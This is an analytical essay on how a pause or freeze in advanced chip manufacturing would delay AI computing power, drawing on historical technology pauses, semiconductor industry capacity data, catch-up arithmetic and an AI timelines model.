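To test the claim that AI would leap forward after a pause, Heninger looked for technologies that showed a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had to have caused the pause. The growth afterwards had to come from better inputs, meaning things the technology depends on, such as engines for vehicles. He searched several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, most of which covered both cost and production. He separately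 considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

Many of the graphs had no clear trend, and many others showed a pause followed by growth at the same rate or a slower one. The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it didn't rise much until 1963, when it began two years of rapid growth. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but engineers had kept improving engines and developed the jet. Jet engines weren't widely available to private buyers until after 1958, and the first jet-powered record came in 1963.

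Even the land speed record is only a partial match, since it didn't quite return to its old trend and then stalled again. Heninger also points out that few people ever spent much money on breaking it. If fast cars had been more important, someone might have put a jet engine in one sooner.

Optical fibre capacity stalled and then returned to trend, which made it look like a better match on the graph. But it stalled because moving from the third generation of the technology to the fourth required three changes to work at the same time, not because of a war or ban. The fourth generation therefore came later than usual and brought a bigger jump. Chipmakers might see a similar jump if they combined several postponed changes after a freeze, although the same approach went wrong with Intel's 10 nm node.

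Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, was a promising case of a ban that ended. Factories in general improved a great deal during those years, and other countries kept making alcohol. Heninger couldn't find good figures for the cost of alcohol before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

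Nuclear power illustrates the difference between recovering an old level and returning to an old trend. American reactors became steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter regulation pushed costs up. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules could cut costs tenfold, to about their level in the 1960s. A full return to the old trend would make reactors around a million times cheaper than today's, which nobody predicts. Chipmakers would also find it easier to recover their old level than to return to their old trend.

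### The dispute over warships

One commenter offered Heninger the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a counterexample. The treaty almost stopped battleship construction until its limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The United States then built only ten new battleships but 141 aircraft carriers, most of them small. Counting a small carrier as 30 percent of a large one, the commenter calculated that the American carrier force grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Aircraft had kept improving while the treaty limited ships, so the navy had much better technology when it began building ships in large numbers.

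Heninger looked into it and consulted a specialist in naval history. The available tonnage figures seemed to show a rebound for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. The figures mixed warships with support vessels, and in places they seemed wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger decided they couldn't support a conclusion, and that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. The specialist added that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, but that without either the treaty or the war, it wouldn't have had more than 30 large carriers by 1945.

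The commenter reasonably argued that a government that treats production as an emergency can multiply output several times in a few years, at least if it has shipyards, steel and workers to draw on. But an increase in output isn't a return to trend, and the commenter conceded that a technology ends up with less total progress after a pause than without one.

Battleships are a closer comparison for node progress, because designers kept working while the yards built almost none. The last American battleship before the building holiday entered service in 1923 and could reach 21 knots. The next entered service in 1941 and could reach 28 knots, so design progress survived an 18-year gap. But there is no good estimate of how fast an American battleship of 1941 would have been without the treaty, and Britain already had a 31-knot capital ship in 1920.

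### Why so few examples prove little

Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate, or a slower one, than jump to where the old trend would have put it. The survey is good evidence that fast catch-up isn't the normal result of a pause, but weaker evidence that it is impossible or even very rare, because few of the several hundred graphs contain the right kind of pause.

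If a quarter of all technologies return to trend after an outside interruption, the chance of finding no full recovery would be 32 percent among four real interruptions and 0.3 percent among 20. Heninger doesn't say how many real interruptions the graphs contain, so readers can't tell which percentage is closer to the truth.

Some of Heninger's explanations for the missing cases also concern whether a hardware freeze would really end, rather than how fast fabs could develop nodes if it did. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. After scientists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, the restrictions that followed the pause were still stricter than those before it.

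Two other explanations do apply to chips. Students and investors leave a field when they think it has no future, and people return more slowly than money does. Progress in an input may also slow when a main customer stops buying. Fast cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so a pause in record attempts didn't slow progress in the engines. Leading-edge chipmakers, by contrast, buy every EUV machine that ASML sells. A freeze on all advanced chips would leave nobody to pay for the next generation of tools, while a freeze that exempted phone chips would preserve most of the demand.

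If node development stopped, node progress therefore seems more likely to stay behind its old trend by about the length of the freeze than to catch up. Pilot lines could shorten the lag by a few years, and the loss of teams could lengthen it. The effect on AI would depend on how much AI chips gain from newer nodes.

### How much AI would lose without new nodes

The gain from moving to a newer node is smaller than the node names suggest. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates that moving an AI chip from 7 nm to 3 nm makes it at best 1.45 times as fast on large language models and 1.3 times as fast across a wider set of AI tasks.

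The article divides a chip's work into three parts. Some operations wait for data from memory, some depend on raw calculating power, and some suffer from delays that neither would cure. If these take up shares $r_{bw}$, $r_c$ and $r_l$ of the running time, and a newer node speeds them up by factors $s_{bw}$, $s_c$ and $s_l$, the total speedup is

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{r_{bw}}{s_{bw}} + \dfrac{r_c}{s_c} + \dfrac{r_l}{s_l}}.$$

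Here $s_{bw}$ is set to 1, because a chip made on an old node can use the same fast memory as one made on a new node. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm makes calculation an estimated 14.5 times as fast. But if 26 percent of the running time is spent waiting for memory, the whole job can never run more than about four times as fast, however good the transistors are. With 64 percent of the time spent on calculation and the remaining 10 percent on other delays, the job runs 2.9 times as fast. The same method gives a 2.0-fold speedup from 12 nm to 7 nm, and dividing 2.9 by 2.0 gives the 1.45-fold speedup from 7 nm to 3 nm.

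In a test, the formula predicted that Nvidia's A100 would run BERT, an early language model, 2.3 times as fast as the older V100. The measured figure was 2.1. The formula overestimated the speedup by more on some other tasks, so if anything it seems to overstate the gains from newer hardware.

This result depends heavily on memory, though. If both chips had twice the memory bandwidth, the same formula would give a gain of about 1.8-fold from 7 nm to 3 nm instead of roughly 1.5-fold, because calculation would take up a larger share of the running time. Better HBM would make new nodes more valuable, so a freeze that also stopped progress in memory would limit the gains from new nodes.

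Design can make up for a lot of what an older node lacks. Galileo, a hypothetical AI chip, would use the old 12 nm node but be tailored closely to AI. It would move data between its cores more efficiently than a graphics processor and leave out circuits that AI doesn't need.

| Modelled 12 nm chip | Compared with | Speed when running AI models | Speed when training them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Galileo, 498 mm² | Nvidia A100 (7 nm) | 2.5 times | 2.2 times |
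| Larger Galileo, 830 mm² | Nvidia H100 (5 nm) | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

Nobody has built either chip. The larger version was also slower than the H100 at training BERT. The paper attributes this to the H100's use of less precise numbers, which Galileo could also use. Chip designers would need to write a lot of new software before customers could use such a chip. The comparison also covers only single chips, not the huge clusters that train today's largest models.

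The advantage also shrank from 2.5-fold to 1.4-fold when the competitor was one node newer. A company can remove a wasteful circuit only once, and Nvidia and Google have already adopted many of the same ideas. After a long freeze on nodes, the easy improvements in design would be gone. Designers could also get both gains by making a better design on a newer node.

Newer nodes also save power, which matters to companies that can't get enough electricity for their data centres. By the article's figures, a transistor at 3 nm uses about 30 percent less power than one at 7 nm and takes up about a third of the area. It costs only about a fifth less, because 3 nm wafers are much more expensive.

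By a rough calculation, missing both steps from 7 nm to 3 nm would reduce performance on language models by a factor of 1.45. The industry would make that up in about five months at the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in AI computing power. The loss is larger in raw calculating speed. The article's figures imply a gain of more than fourfold between those nodes, equal to a little over a year and a half of growth. That gain is close to the upper limit, because a chip with nearly three times as many transistors, each using 30 percent less power, would need about twice as much electricity even without running any faster.

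So chipmakers could stay five years behind on nodes indefinitely while AI computing power lagged by five months to about a year and a half, as long as they could still build more fabs and improve designs, memory and packaging.

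## Whether money and demand would rebuild capacity quickly

Restarting idle fabs would restore only the capacity the industry had before the freeze. To return to the old trend, chipmakers would also have to build the fabs that the freeze prevented. That is a much larger job, and most of its steps take years no matter how much buyers are willing to pay.

ASML (2026) expected in July to have capacity to build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase that capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent increase in 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

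Suppose a freeze stopped all deliveries from the start of 2027 to the end of 2031. Even if ASML's output would otherwise have levelled off at 110 machines a year, chipmakers would go without about 525 machines. By the end of 2026, ASML will have sold fewer than 400 in total. If it restarted in 2032 at 65 a year, it would need eight years to make the missing machines. If it increased output by 30 percent a year from there, it would need nearly five, and the industry would have as many machines in late 2036 as it would otherwise have had at the end of 2031.

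### How long each step takes

Epoch AI has estimated how long each step in expanding AI computing power takes, from the decision to invest until the new capacity is in use. Figures from 2026 mostly agree with these estimates.

| Step | Epoch AI's estimate | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying finished AI chips | About 6 months | Chips are scarce, so some buyers wait longer |
| Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years, or up to 3 for a very large one | Cloud companies say they began arranging power 5 to 6 years ago |
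| Getting tools, mainly from ASML | 12 to 18 months | Some customers are asking about orders for 2029 and 2030 |
| Upgrading a fab | About 2 years | TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | 4 to 5 years | TSMC needs 2 to 3 years to build, then 1 to 2 to expand production |
| Developing and ramping a new node | Not estimated | TSMC says 5 to 7 years |

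The figures for TSMC's new fabs come from its chief executive, C.C. Wei, quoted in TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand*. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. Wei expected this spending to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, with most of the benefit coming in 2028 and 2029.

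Some of these steps can overlap, so adding up all the rows could overstate the total time. For example, a company can order tools while builders are still working on the fab. Fabs that were half-built when the freeze began could also save time, though much work remains after a building is finished. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by January 2026, but TSMC planned to spend the year installing tools and didn't expect high-volume production until the second half of 2027.

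Existing fabs can expand faster. ASML sells upgrades that let its machines process more wafers, and Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that servicing and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that TSMC has pushed its 3 nm lines to or above their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance. Upgrades would help in the first two years after a freeze, but delaying maintenance would be a bad idea on machines that had just spent years idle.

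### Which step would limit growth

Data centres probably wouldn't be the main limit at first. Companies would have buildings full of ageing chips that they could replace with new ones. Power might become a limit later, since few companies would have built new power plants for chips they couldn't buy.

The supply of processor dies could also grow quickly if AI companies outbid phone makers for the restarted wafers. AI chips used only about 12 percent of advanced logic production in 2025, so they could take several times as much without any new fabs. CNAS notes that AI companies have already expanded in this way. A freeze on all advanced chips would preserve this room to expand, which makes a fast catch-up more likely.

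Packaging has a smaller reserve, because AI chips already use nearly all of the most advanced lines, but companies can add lines fairly fast. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in early 2025 that packaging capacity had quadrupled in under two years. Analysts expected TSMC's main packaging lines to grow from 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to at least 120,000 by the end of 2026. Even so, Wei said in July 2026 that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth, according to TSMC.

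Memory supply would be harder to increase. AI already accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, which manufacturers also stack to make HBM, so AI companies couldn't double their supply even by buying all of it. To expand production, memory makers would need new clean rooms, which take years to build. Memory would probably limit AI chip output more than anything else for the first two or three years after a restart.

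New memory and logic fabs would then be ready for their tools, and EUV machines would become the limit. ASML increased its EUV output by more than 45 percent in 2026, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the company's July call. In October, ASML still said that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 wouldn't fully meet demand. Sixty-five new machines add only about 20 percent to the number in use, while the number of AI chips has been growing about 60 percent a year. AI companies can outgrow the supply of machines only while they can take wafers from other products.

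All of this assumes that ASML and its suppliers could resume at their 2026 pace. If they had lost skilled workers or parts makers, the supply of EUV machines might limit rebuilding from the start.

### The slump of 2008–09

The chip industry has recovered from a collapse in demand before. During the financial crisis, TSMC's revenue fell by more than half between the third quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009. Fabs across the industry were using less than 60 percent of their capacity in early 2009, but close to 90 percent by the end of the year.

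Worldwide chip sales fell from about $256 billion in 2007 to $226 billion in 2009, then jumped to $298 billion in 2010. If sales had kept growing after 2007 at their average rate from 2000 to 2007, they would have reached about $281 billion in 2010. By this measure, the industry caught up within a year. Investment recovered too, and TSMC more than doubled its capital spending in 2010, to about $5.9 billion.

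The slump had little visible effect on new nodes. Intel kept to its two-year schedule, starting production of 45 nm chips in late 2007, 32 nm in late 2009 and 22 nm in late 2011. TSMC took three years to get from 40 nm in late 2008 to 28 nm in late 2011, about a year longer than its previous step. But it had yield problems at 40 nm and changed its transistor materials at 28 nm, and either could explain the delay.

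This is good evidence that demand can refill existing fabs within a year, but those fabs had never closed. Companies kept most of their staff and continued their research. TSMC laid off several hundred people and invited them back a few months later. The slump was also so short that few fabs went unbuilt. An industry returning from a five-year freeze would fill its old fabs and then need hundreds of machines that had never been made.

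### The memory cuts of 2022–23 and the later shortage

Memory makers cut more deeply when sales of phones and computers fell after the pandemic. Micron reduced the number of wafers it started by about 20 percent in November 2022 and by almost 30 percent by mid-2023. Its capital spending fell from about $12 billion in its 2022 financial year to $7 billion in 2023. SK hynix cut its investment by more than half. Samsung waited until April 2023 to announce lower production and largely kept investing.

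Production recovered once prices rose, but capacity did not fully recover. Micron expected to end its 2024 financial year with over 10 percent less wafer capacity than at its 2022 peak, partly because it had moved tools to newer processes that need more steps.

A severe shortage followed. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025, and prices for NAND flash, which stores data long-term, rose more than 300 percent, according to CNAS. Analysts expected the shortage and higher prices to shrink the phone market by 13 percent in 2026. SK hynix's chief executive thought the shortage could last until 2030.

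CNAS lists the investment cuts as one of several causes. Another is the growing amount of HBM in each AI chip. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so a company that moved a fifth of its wafers to HBM would produce about 14 percent less memory in total. Memory cells have also nearly stopped getting denser, so manufacturers have to build more fabs than they used to for the same increase in output.

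AI demand seems to have mattered much more than the cuts. If the industry would have had 15 percent more capacity without the cuts, that would have postponed the shortage by less than five months, assuming AI used half of all DRAM and AI demand was doubling every year.

TSMC's experience supports the same conclusion. It was using only about 70 percent of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025 but had reached the limit by late that year.

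The cuts probably made the memory shortage earlier and deeper rather than causing it. They also show how long the effects of a gap in investment can last. A memory fab started in 2023 might have been producing by 2026, but if the company delayed the start until 2026, customers might have to wait until 2029 for its chips. A freeze would create the same kind of gap, but across the whole industry and for longer.

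### Would a pause in AI also slow hardware?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post from August 2023, disputes the compute overhang argument's assumption that chips would keep improving during a pause in AI training. AI progress depends on chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including software tools and concentrations of skilled people. AI labs' expected spending helps pay for all of these.

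The post argues that if a pause reduced that spending, companies would invest less in chip research and new production, and fewer people would enter the field. Many inputs also depend on one another in sequence. Labs might therefore need almost as long to use an overhang after the pause as they would have needed to make the same progress without a pause. The writer finds a sharp jump more plausible if a pause holds back only one input while the rest continue as before.

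One commenter replied that the first training runs after a three-year pause could be effectively about 32,000 times as large as those before it. The commenter assumed that Nvidia might release three new generations of graphics chips during the pause, each four times as good as the last, so a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing power. Better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and larger budgets a factor of eight.

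The hardware part of this was far too optimistic. The average AI chip's performance has grown about 1.6-fold a year, or roughly fourfold in three years, not 64-fold. But a fourfold gain during a pause would still be an overhang, so the commenter's basic objection still holds.

The two also disagreed about what the chip shortage of 2023 meant. The writer took it as a sign that manufacturers were cautious even in a boom, and would be more cautious if their largest customers bought less. The commenter offered two other explanations: physical limits on how fast anyone can build, and Nvidia's near-monopoly, which meant the company could earn more by selling fewer chips at higher prices.

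If Nvidia was holding back supply, competition after a freeze could increase output quickly, but if construction was the limit, more competitors would only join the same queue for tools. The evidence from 2026 favours physical limits and cautious manufacturers, rather than Nvidia's market power, as the explanation. TSMC reportedly turned down Nvidia's request for more capacity. TSMC has market power of its own, but new rivals couldn't quickly weaken it. Wei says a customer moving to a different foundry needs about five years to learn its technology, test designs and ramp up production.

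The commenter also pointed out that Nvidia sells chips for video games, and that people would keep using existing AI models during a pause. The second point has become much stronger since 2023. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, according to CNAS, and serving those customers takes a lot of chips. A pause that only limited training would probably leave chipmakers with plenty of demand.

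Unlike a training pause, a hardware freeze would directly stop chip sales. If it covered only AI chips, phone makers might not replace the lost income. High-performance computing, which includes AI, provided 66 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and smartphones provided 22 percent. Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*, argues that customers outside AI aren't keen to pay for ever more expensive chips. So the post's argument is stronger for a hardware freeze than for the training pause it was written about.

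Another commenter thought these effects would take time. Research spending might not fall for a few years because companies have existing commitments, and people would avoid the field only if they expected a pause to last more than about five years. That seems right for a short freeze with a fixed end date, but less convincing for one that governments might keep renewing.

### How cautious chipmakers were during a boom

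Chipmakers hesitated to expand even when nobody was threatening to ban their products. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but TSMC and the major memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. TSMC's capital spending was $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In July 2026, more than three and a half years into the AI boom, TSMC raised its plan for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

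Wei told analysts in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. He had spent months questioning cloud companies and checking their finances. In July he said he believed each customer's forecast but not the total: "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC now checks the progress of AI data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

TSMC gave no firm schedule for an extra $100 billion of investment in Arizona. Morningstar suspects the company wanted to stay flexible in case the AI boom slowed for a while.

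Chipmakers have good reasons to be careful about adding capacity. During the pandemic, customers ordered the same chips from several suppliers to be sure of getting enough, and manufacturers that mistook these orders for real demand built too much. Boom and bust cycles have reduced the number of major memory makers from over 20 in the 1990s to three. An analyst told Tom's Hardware that companies don't want to be left in seven or eight years with capacity they can't use. Toolmakers have the same problem. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that ASML has to commit resources before it delivers a machine, while its customers' plans and trade restrictions may still change.

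After a freeze, the same customers would probably place large duplicate orders again. Chipmakers would know that demand was high but not how much of it would last.

### The fear of a second freeze

Investors would also have to consider that governments might stop production again. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, takes three years to build and then earns a profit of $R$ a year for ten years, before counting the cost of the fab. Investors want a return of 10 percent a year, and each year there is a chance $p$ of a new freeze that makes the fab worthless. They break even if

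$$20 = \sum_{t=4}^{13} R\left(\frac{1-p}{1.1}\right)^{t}.$$

| Yearly chance of a new freeze | Yearly profit needed |
|---|---|
| None | $4.3 billion |
| 5% | $6.4 billion |
| 10% | $9.4 billion |
| 20% | $20.3 billion |

A 10 percent risk of a second freeze more than doubles the profit investors need. The table overstates this effect if the freeze would be short or if owners could use the fab for permitted chips. But it leaves out the risk of demand falling for ordinary reasons.

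Pent-up demand could raise prices enough to compensate investors for a moderate risk. Desperate buyers drove prices very high during the memory shortage, and after a freeze far more kinds of chips would be scarce. At a 20 percent yearly risk, however, a fab would have to earn back its entire cost every year. Investors would more likely put their money into restarting and upgrading old fabs, which pays off sooner.

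Epoch AI expects investors to be careful even without this risk. They would expand perhaps tenfold, see whether the new capacity makes money, and then decide whether to continue, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Longer construction times delay each decision. After a freeze, investors might at first finance only enough new fabs to find out whether governments would let them operate.

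Governments could speed this up with subsidies, but the subsidies would have to be large. In the example above, a government would have to pay about a third of a fab's cost to offset a 5 percent yearly risk, and over half to offset a 10 percent risk. The CHIPS Act's $39 billion is less than TSMC alone plans to invest in 2026.

How the freeze ended would affect both government subsidies and investors' fear of another freeze. If the agreement collapsed and countries began to race, governments might pay almost any price for new fabs, and investors would have less reason to expect another agreement soon. If governments lifted the freeze gradually and kept the power to bring it back, investors would take the risk of another freeze seriously.

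Companies already favour customers whose orders seem secure. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty delayed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Nvidia moved its production capacity at TSMC to chips that American companies had definitely ordered. TSMC also reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. After a freeze aimed at AI, a foundry might prefer to build its first new lines for phone chips, which governments would be less likely to ban again.

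A government could instead promise to compensate fab owners if it stopped production again. The promise would cost nothing unless there was a second freeze, and it would remove much of the risk for investors. It would also make a second freeze more expensive, so a government that wanted to keep that option might refuse to make the promise.

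## How the kind and length of freeze change the delay

The delay depends on how long the freeze lasts, how long chipmakers then take to regain their old output, and how fast output grows after that. Growth matters because the output they would have reached without a freeze keeps rising while they try to catch up.

### The arithmetic of lag

Suppose governments hold AI chip output flat for three years, when it would otherwise have kept growing at the 2.5-fold a year that Epoch AI estimates. At the end, output is $2.5^3$, or about 16, times below the trend. By the catch-up formula given earlier, an industry that wants to close a lag of $L$ years in $T$ years has to multiply its output each year by

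$$h = g^{\,1+L/T},$$

where $g$ is the trend's annual growth. For a three-year lag and a five-year recovery, $h$ is $2.5^{1.6}$, or about 4.3. After five years of such growth, the industry would be making about 1,500 times as much computing power a year as it did during the freeze.

That would be very fast by recent standards. Newly installed AI computing power grew 2.7-fold in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year, but a single company can do that partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which the whole industry can't. AI chip sales grew sixfold in 2023, but only for one year and from a much smaller base.

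If the industry takes a year after the freeze ends to regain its old output, it will then be four years behind the trend. If output then grows 3.5-fold a year, each year of growth equals 1.37 years of trend growth, so the lag shrinks by 0.37 years annually and catching up takes about eleven years. At threefold growth, catching up would take 20 years. At twofold growth, the industry would fall another quarter of a year behind every year.

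More generally, the lag $t$ years after the industry regains its old output is

$$L(t) = F + r - b - t\left(\frac{\ln h}{\ln g} - 1\right).$$

$F$ is the length of the freeze, and $r$ is the time chipmakers need to regain their old output after the freeze ends. $b$ is the progress made during the freeze, such as better chip designs, measured in years of trend growth.

### A trend that was slowing anyway

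The formula assumes that the trend would have kept its pace, which is doubtful over a long period. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every year. Five large technology companies planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026. If half of that goes to AI hardware, eight doublings would raise annual spending to about $90 trillion, not far below what the world economy produces now. Spending across the industry may grow more slowly than spending on the largest systems, and AI may enlarge the economy. Even so, 2.5-fold growth probably can't last through a freeze and a long recovery.

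Output would return to trend sooner if the trend slowed. Suppose the trend grows 2.5-fold a year during the four lost years and 1.5-fold a year after that. Output restarts 39-fold below the trend. If it then grows 3.5-fold a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.3 each year and closes in a little over four years. If the trend instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the gap would shrink by a factor of 1.4 each year and take eleven years to close.

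This works only if the recovering industry isn't subject to whatever slowed the trend. If the trend would have slowed because AI companies ran out of money or customers at a very high level of output, an industry far below that level could still grow quickly. But a shortage of EUV machines would slow the recovery as well as the trend. If recovery growth fell in proportion, from 3.5-fold to 2.1-fold, catching up would again take eleven years.

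### Three illustrative freezes

The table applies the formula to three of the five kinds of freeze: a stop on AI chips alone, a warm idle of all leading-edge fabs, and a dismantled supply chain. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, and all assume a steady 2.5-fold trend. The last column is rounded to the nearest half year for the three-year freezes and to the nearest year for the ten-year freeze.

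| Freeze | Version | Years to regain old output | Years of progress made meanwhile | Yearly growth afterwards | Lag when old output returns | Lag five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years without AI chips | Favourable | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5-fold | 2.5 years | 0.5 years |
| | Middle | 1 | 0.5 | 3-fold | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |
| | Unfavourable | 2 | 0 | 2.5-fold | 5 years | 5 years |
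| Three years of warm idle | Favourable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3-fold | 3 years | 2 years |
| | Middle | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5-fold | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| | Unfavourable | 3 | 0 | 2-fold | 6 years | 7 years |
| Ten years after dismantling | Favourable | 7 | 0 | 3-fold | 17 years | 16 years |
| | Middle | 12 | 0 | 2.5-fold | 22 years | 22 years |
| | Unfavourable | 20 | 0 | 2-fold | 30 years | 31 years |

### Three years without AI chips

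The damage from this freeze depends on which production steps serve mainly AI. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took only about 12 percent of advanced logic production, but over 90 percent of CoWoS packaging and over 90 percent of HBM by value. Epoch AI calculated these shares by using chip sales, die sizes and yields to work out how many wafers the companies needed, then comparing the result with world supply. It shifted the supply figures to account for production time, because fabs make processor dies about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, and packaging happens about eight weeks before.

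The logic share is about 400,000 of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm, or roughly 12 percent. Most of the inputs are estimates, since companies don't publish their chip volumes or yields, but the gap between 12 and 90 percent is so wide that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

The skills most at risk are therefore in memory and packaging. HBM workers thin memory chips, connect them with vertical wires and bond them into stacks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that CoWoS needs denser wiring than conventional packaging can achieve, and few products besides AI chips need it. Teams that stopped for three years would lose practice at joining large processors and memory stacks without cracking or warping them, and at finding which part caused a finished package to fail. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*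 (2026) reports that the CoWoS shortage has spread to makers of packaging equipment, substrates and materials, so these suppliers would also lose many orders if AI-chip production stopped.

Engineers who etch, print and inspect logic wafers would have been fairly safe from a freeze in 2025, because phones and other products needed the same skills. That protection is weakening. AI accounts for just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, which draws on the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* puts the share at 86 percent for 2027. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12 percent, which also covers older 4 and 5 nm production. But a freeze that began in 2028 could leave most 3 nm lines short of work, at least until phone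 and computer makers took up the free capacity. Many phone makers are already moving to 2 nm, so their orders would keep the 2 nm lines busy without refilling the 3 nm ones.

The middle version allows a year to retrain packaging and memory teams and requalify their products. It also assumes that chip designers keep working and can use newer nodes developed for phones. If they recovered all the per-chip improvement the industry had missed, the gain would equal about a year and a half of trend growth. The middle version counts only half a year because stalled memory technology would limit the new designs.

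Threefold annual growth afterwards would mean roughly doubling the number of chips and making each one 1.5 times as powerful every year. That is ambitious, but packaging capacity quadrupled in under two years during the recent boom, and AI companies could take logic wafers back from phone makers. SemiAnalysis calculates, according to The Decoder, that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers used for smartphones would be enough for about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin chips. Memory makers could also switch some clean rooms from ordinary memory back to HBM.

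Growth after the restart has the largest effect on the lag in this case. If everything else stays at its middle value, raising growth from 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold cuts the lag five years later by 1.8 years. Varying the restart time across its full range changes that lag by 1.5 years, and varying design progress across its range changes it by one year.

### Three years of warm idle

In a warm idle, logic fabs would lose practice like everyone else. The middle version allows half a year to get the fabs running and another year to bring yields back. A single fab could restart in weeks or months, but many fabs would compete for the same toolmakers' engineers. The favourable version assumes owners kept running test wafers and paid their staff to stay. The unfavourable one adds time to train replacements and requalify suppliers.

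The middle version assumes growth at the old rate. A shortage of new EUV machines after three years without orders would slow growth, but AI companies could speed it up by outbidding phone makers for wafers. They would have fewer wafers left to gain if AI chips already used most 3 nm wafers when the freeze began. In the unfavourable version, the number of chips grows only 1.25-fold a year, close to what new EUV machines alone would allow. With each chip also improving 1.6-fold a year, output doubles annually.

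Over the first five years, the restart time affects the lag slightly more than later growth does. Varying the restart time from half a year to three years changes the lag by 2.5 years, while varying growth across its range changes it by 2.2 years. After ten years, growth matters far more because its effect accumulates, unlike that of a slow restart.

A longer warm idle adds to the lag year for year, and it can also slow the restart. In the simple staffing model used earlier, experienced workers can triple the trained workforce in two years, so one round of training is enough if at least a third of the staff remain. That holds for freezes of up to 21 years if 5 percent of staff leave each year, almost seven years if 15 percent leave, and only three years if 30 percent leave. After longer freezes, companies need a second round. Continuing to pay engineers during a five-year freeze could therefore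 matter a great deal, because it could keep enough of them to avoid a second round.

### Ten years after dismantling

After a dismantling, the lag depends mostly on how long rebuilding takes. Varying the rebuilding time across the table's range, from seven to 20 years, changes the lag by 13 years, while varying later growth across its range changes the lag by about two years over the first five years.

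The seven-year estimate optimistically assumes that toolmakers kept good drawings and some of their former staff, produced new EUV machines in about five years, and installed them in fabs built in the meantime. The 20-year estimate is based on the roughly 18 years ASML took to get from its first EUV prototype to commercial chips. Twelve years is near the lower end of the 10 to 20 years that the advocate of dismantling suggested. It would be too long if a government had secretly kept a production line running, and too short if most of the smaller suppliers had gone for good.

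The steady trend is implausible over such a long period. In the middle version, output regains its old level 22 years after the freeze began, when the trend would have multiplied it more than 500 million times. A more believable trend might grow 2.5-fold a year for three years and 1.5-fold a year for four, then level off at about 80 times its starting point. An industry growing 2.5-fold a year would reach that plateau just under five years after regaining its old output. It would arrive about 20 years late, but its output would then match that of an industry that had never stopped. The length of the delay therefore depends mainly on how long rebuilding takes, and whether the industry ever catches up depends mainly on whether the trend would have flattened.

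### From chips to AI timelines

Someone who wants to slow AI cares more about when AI systems reach dangerous abilities than about chip output. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach several of these abilities. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

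In spring 2026, someone who works on the model used it to estimate what would happen if computing power for training and experiments stopped growing. The run used the parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, preferred at the time.

| When growth stops | Automated Coder arrives | Time from the stop to that date | Further time until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | | 1.3 years |
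| Start of 2027 | 2039 | About 12 years instead of 3 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 2.2 years instead of 1.2 | 4 years |

Waiting two years to stop growth reduces the delay in automated coding from about nine years to one, partly because companies keep all the computing power they already have. By 2029 they would have had two more years of growth, with computing power for experiments nearly tripling each year in the model, and would be much closer to the milestone.

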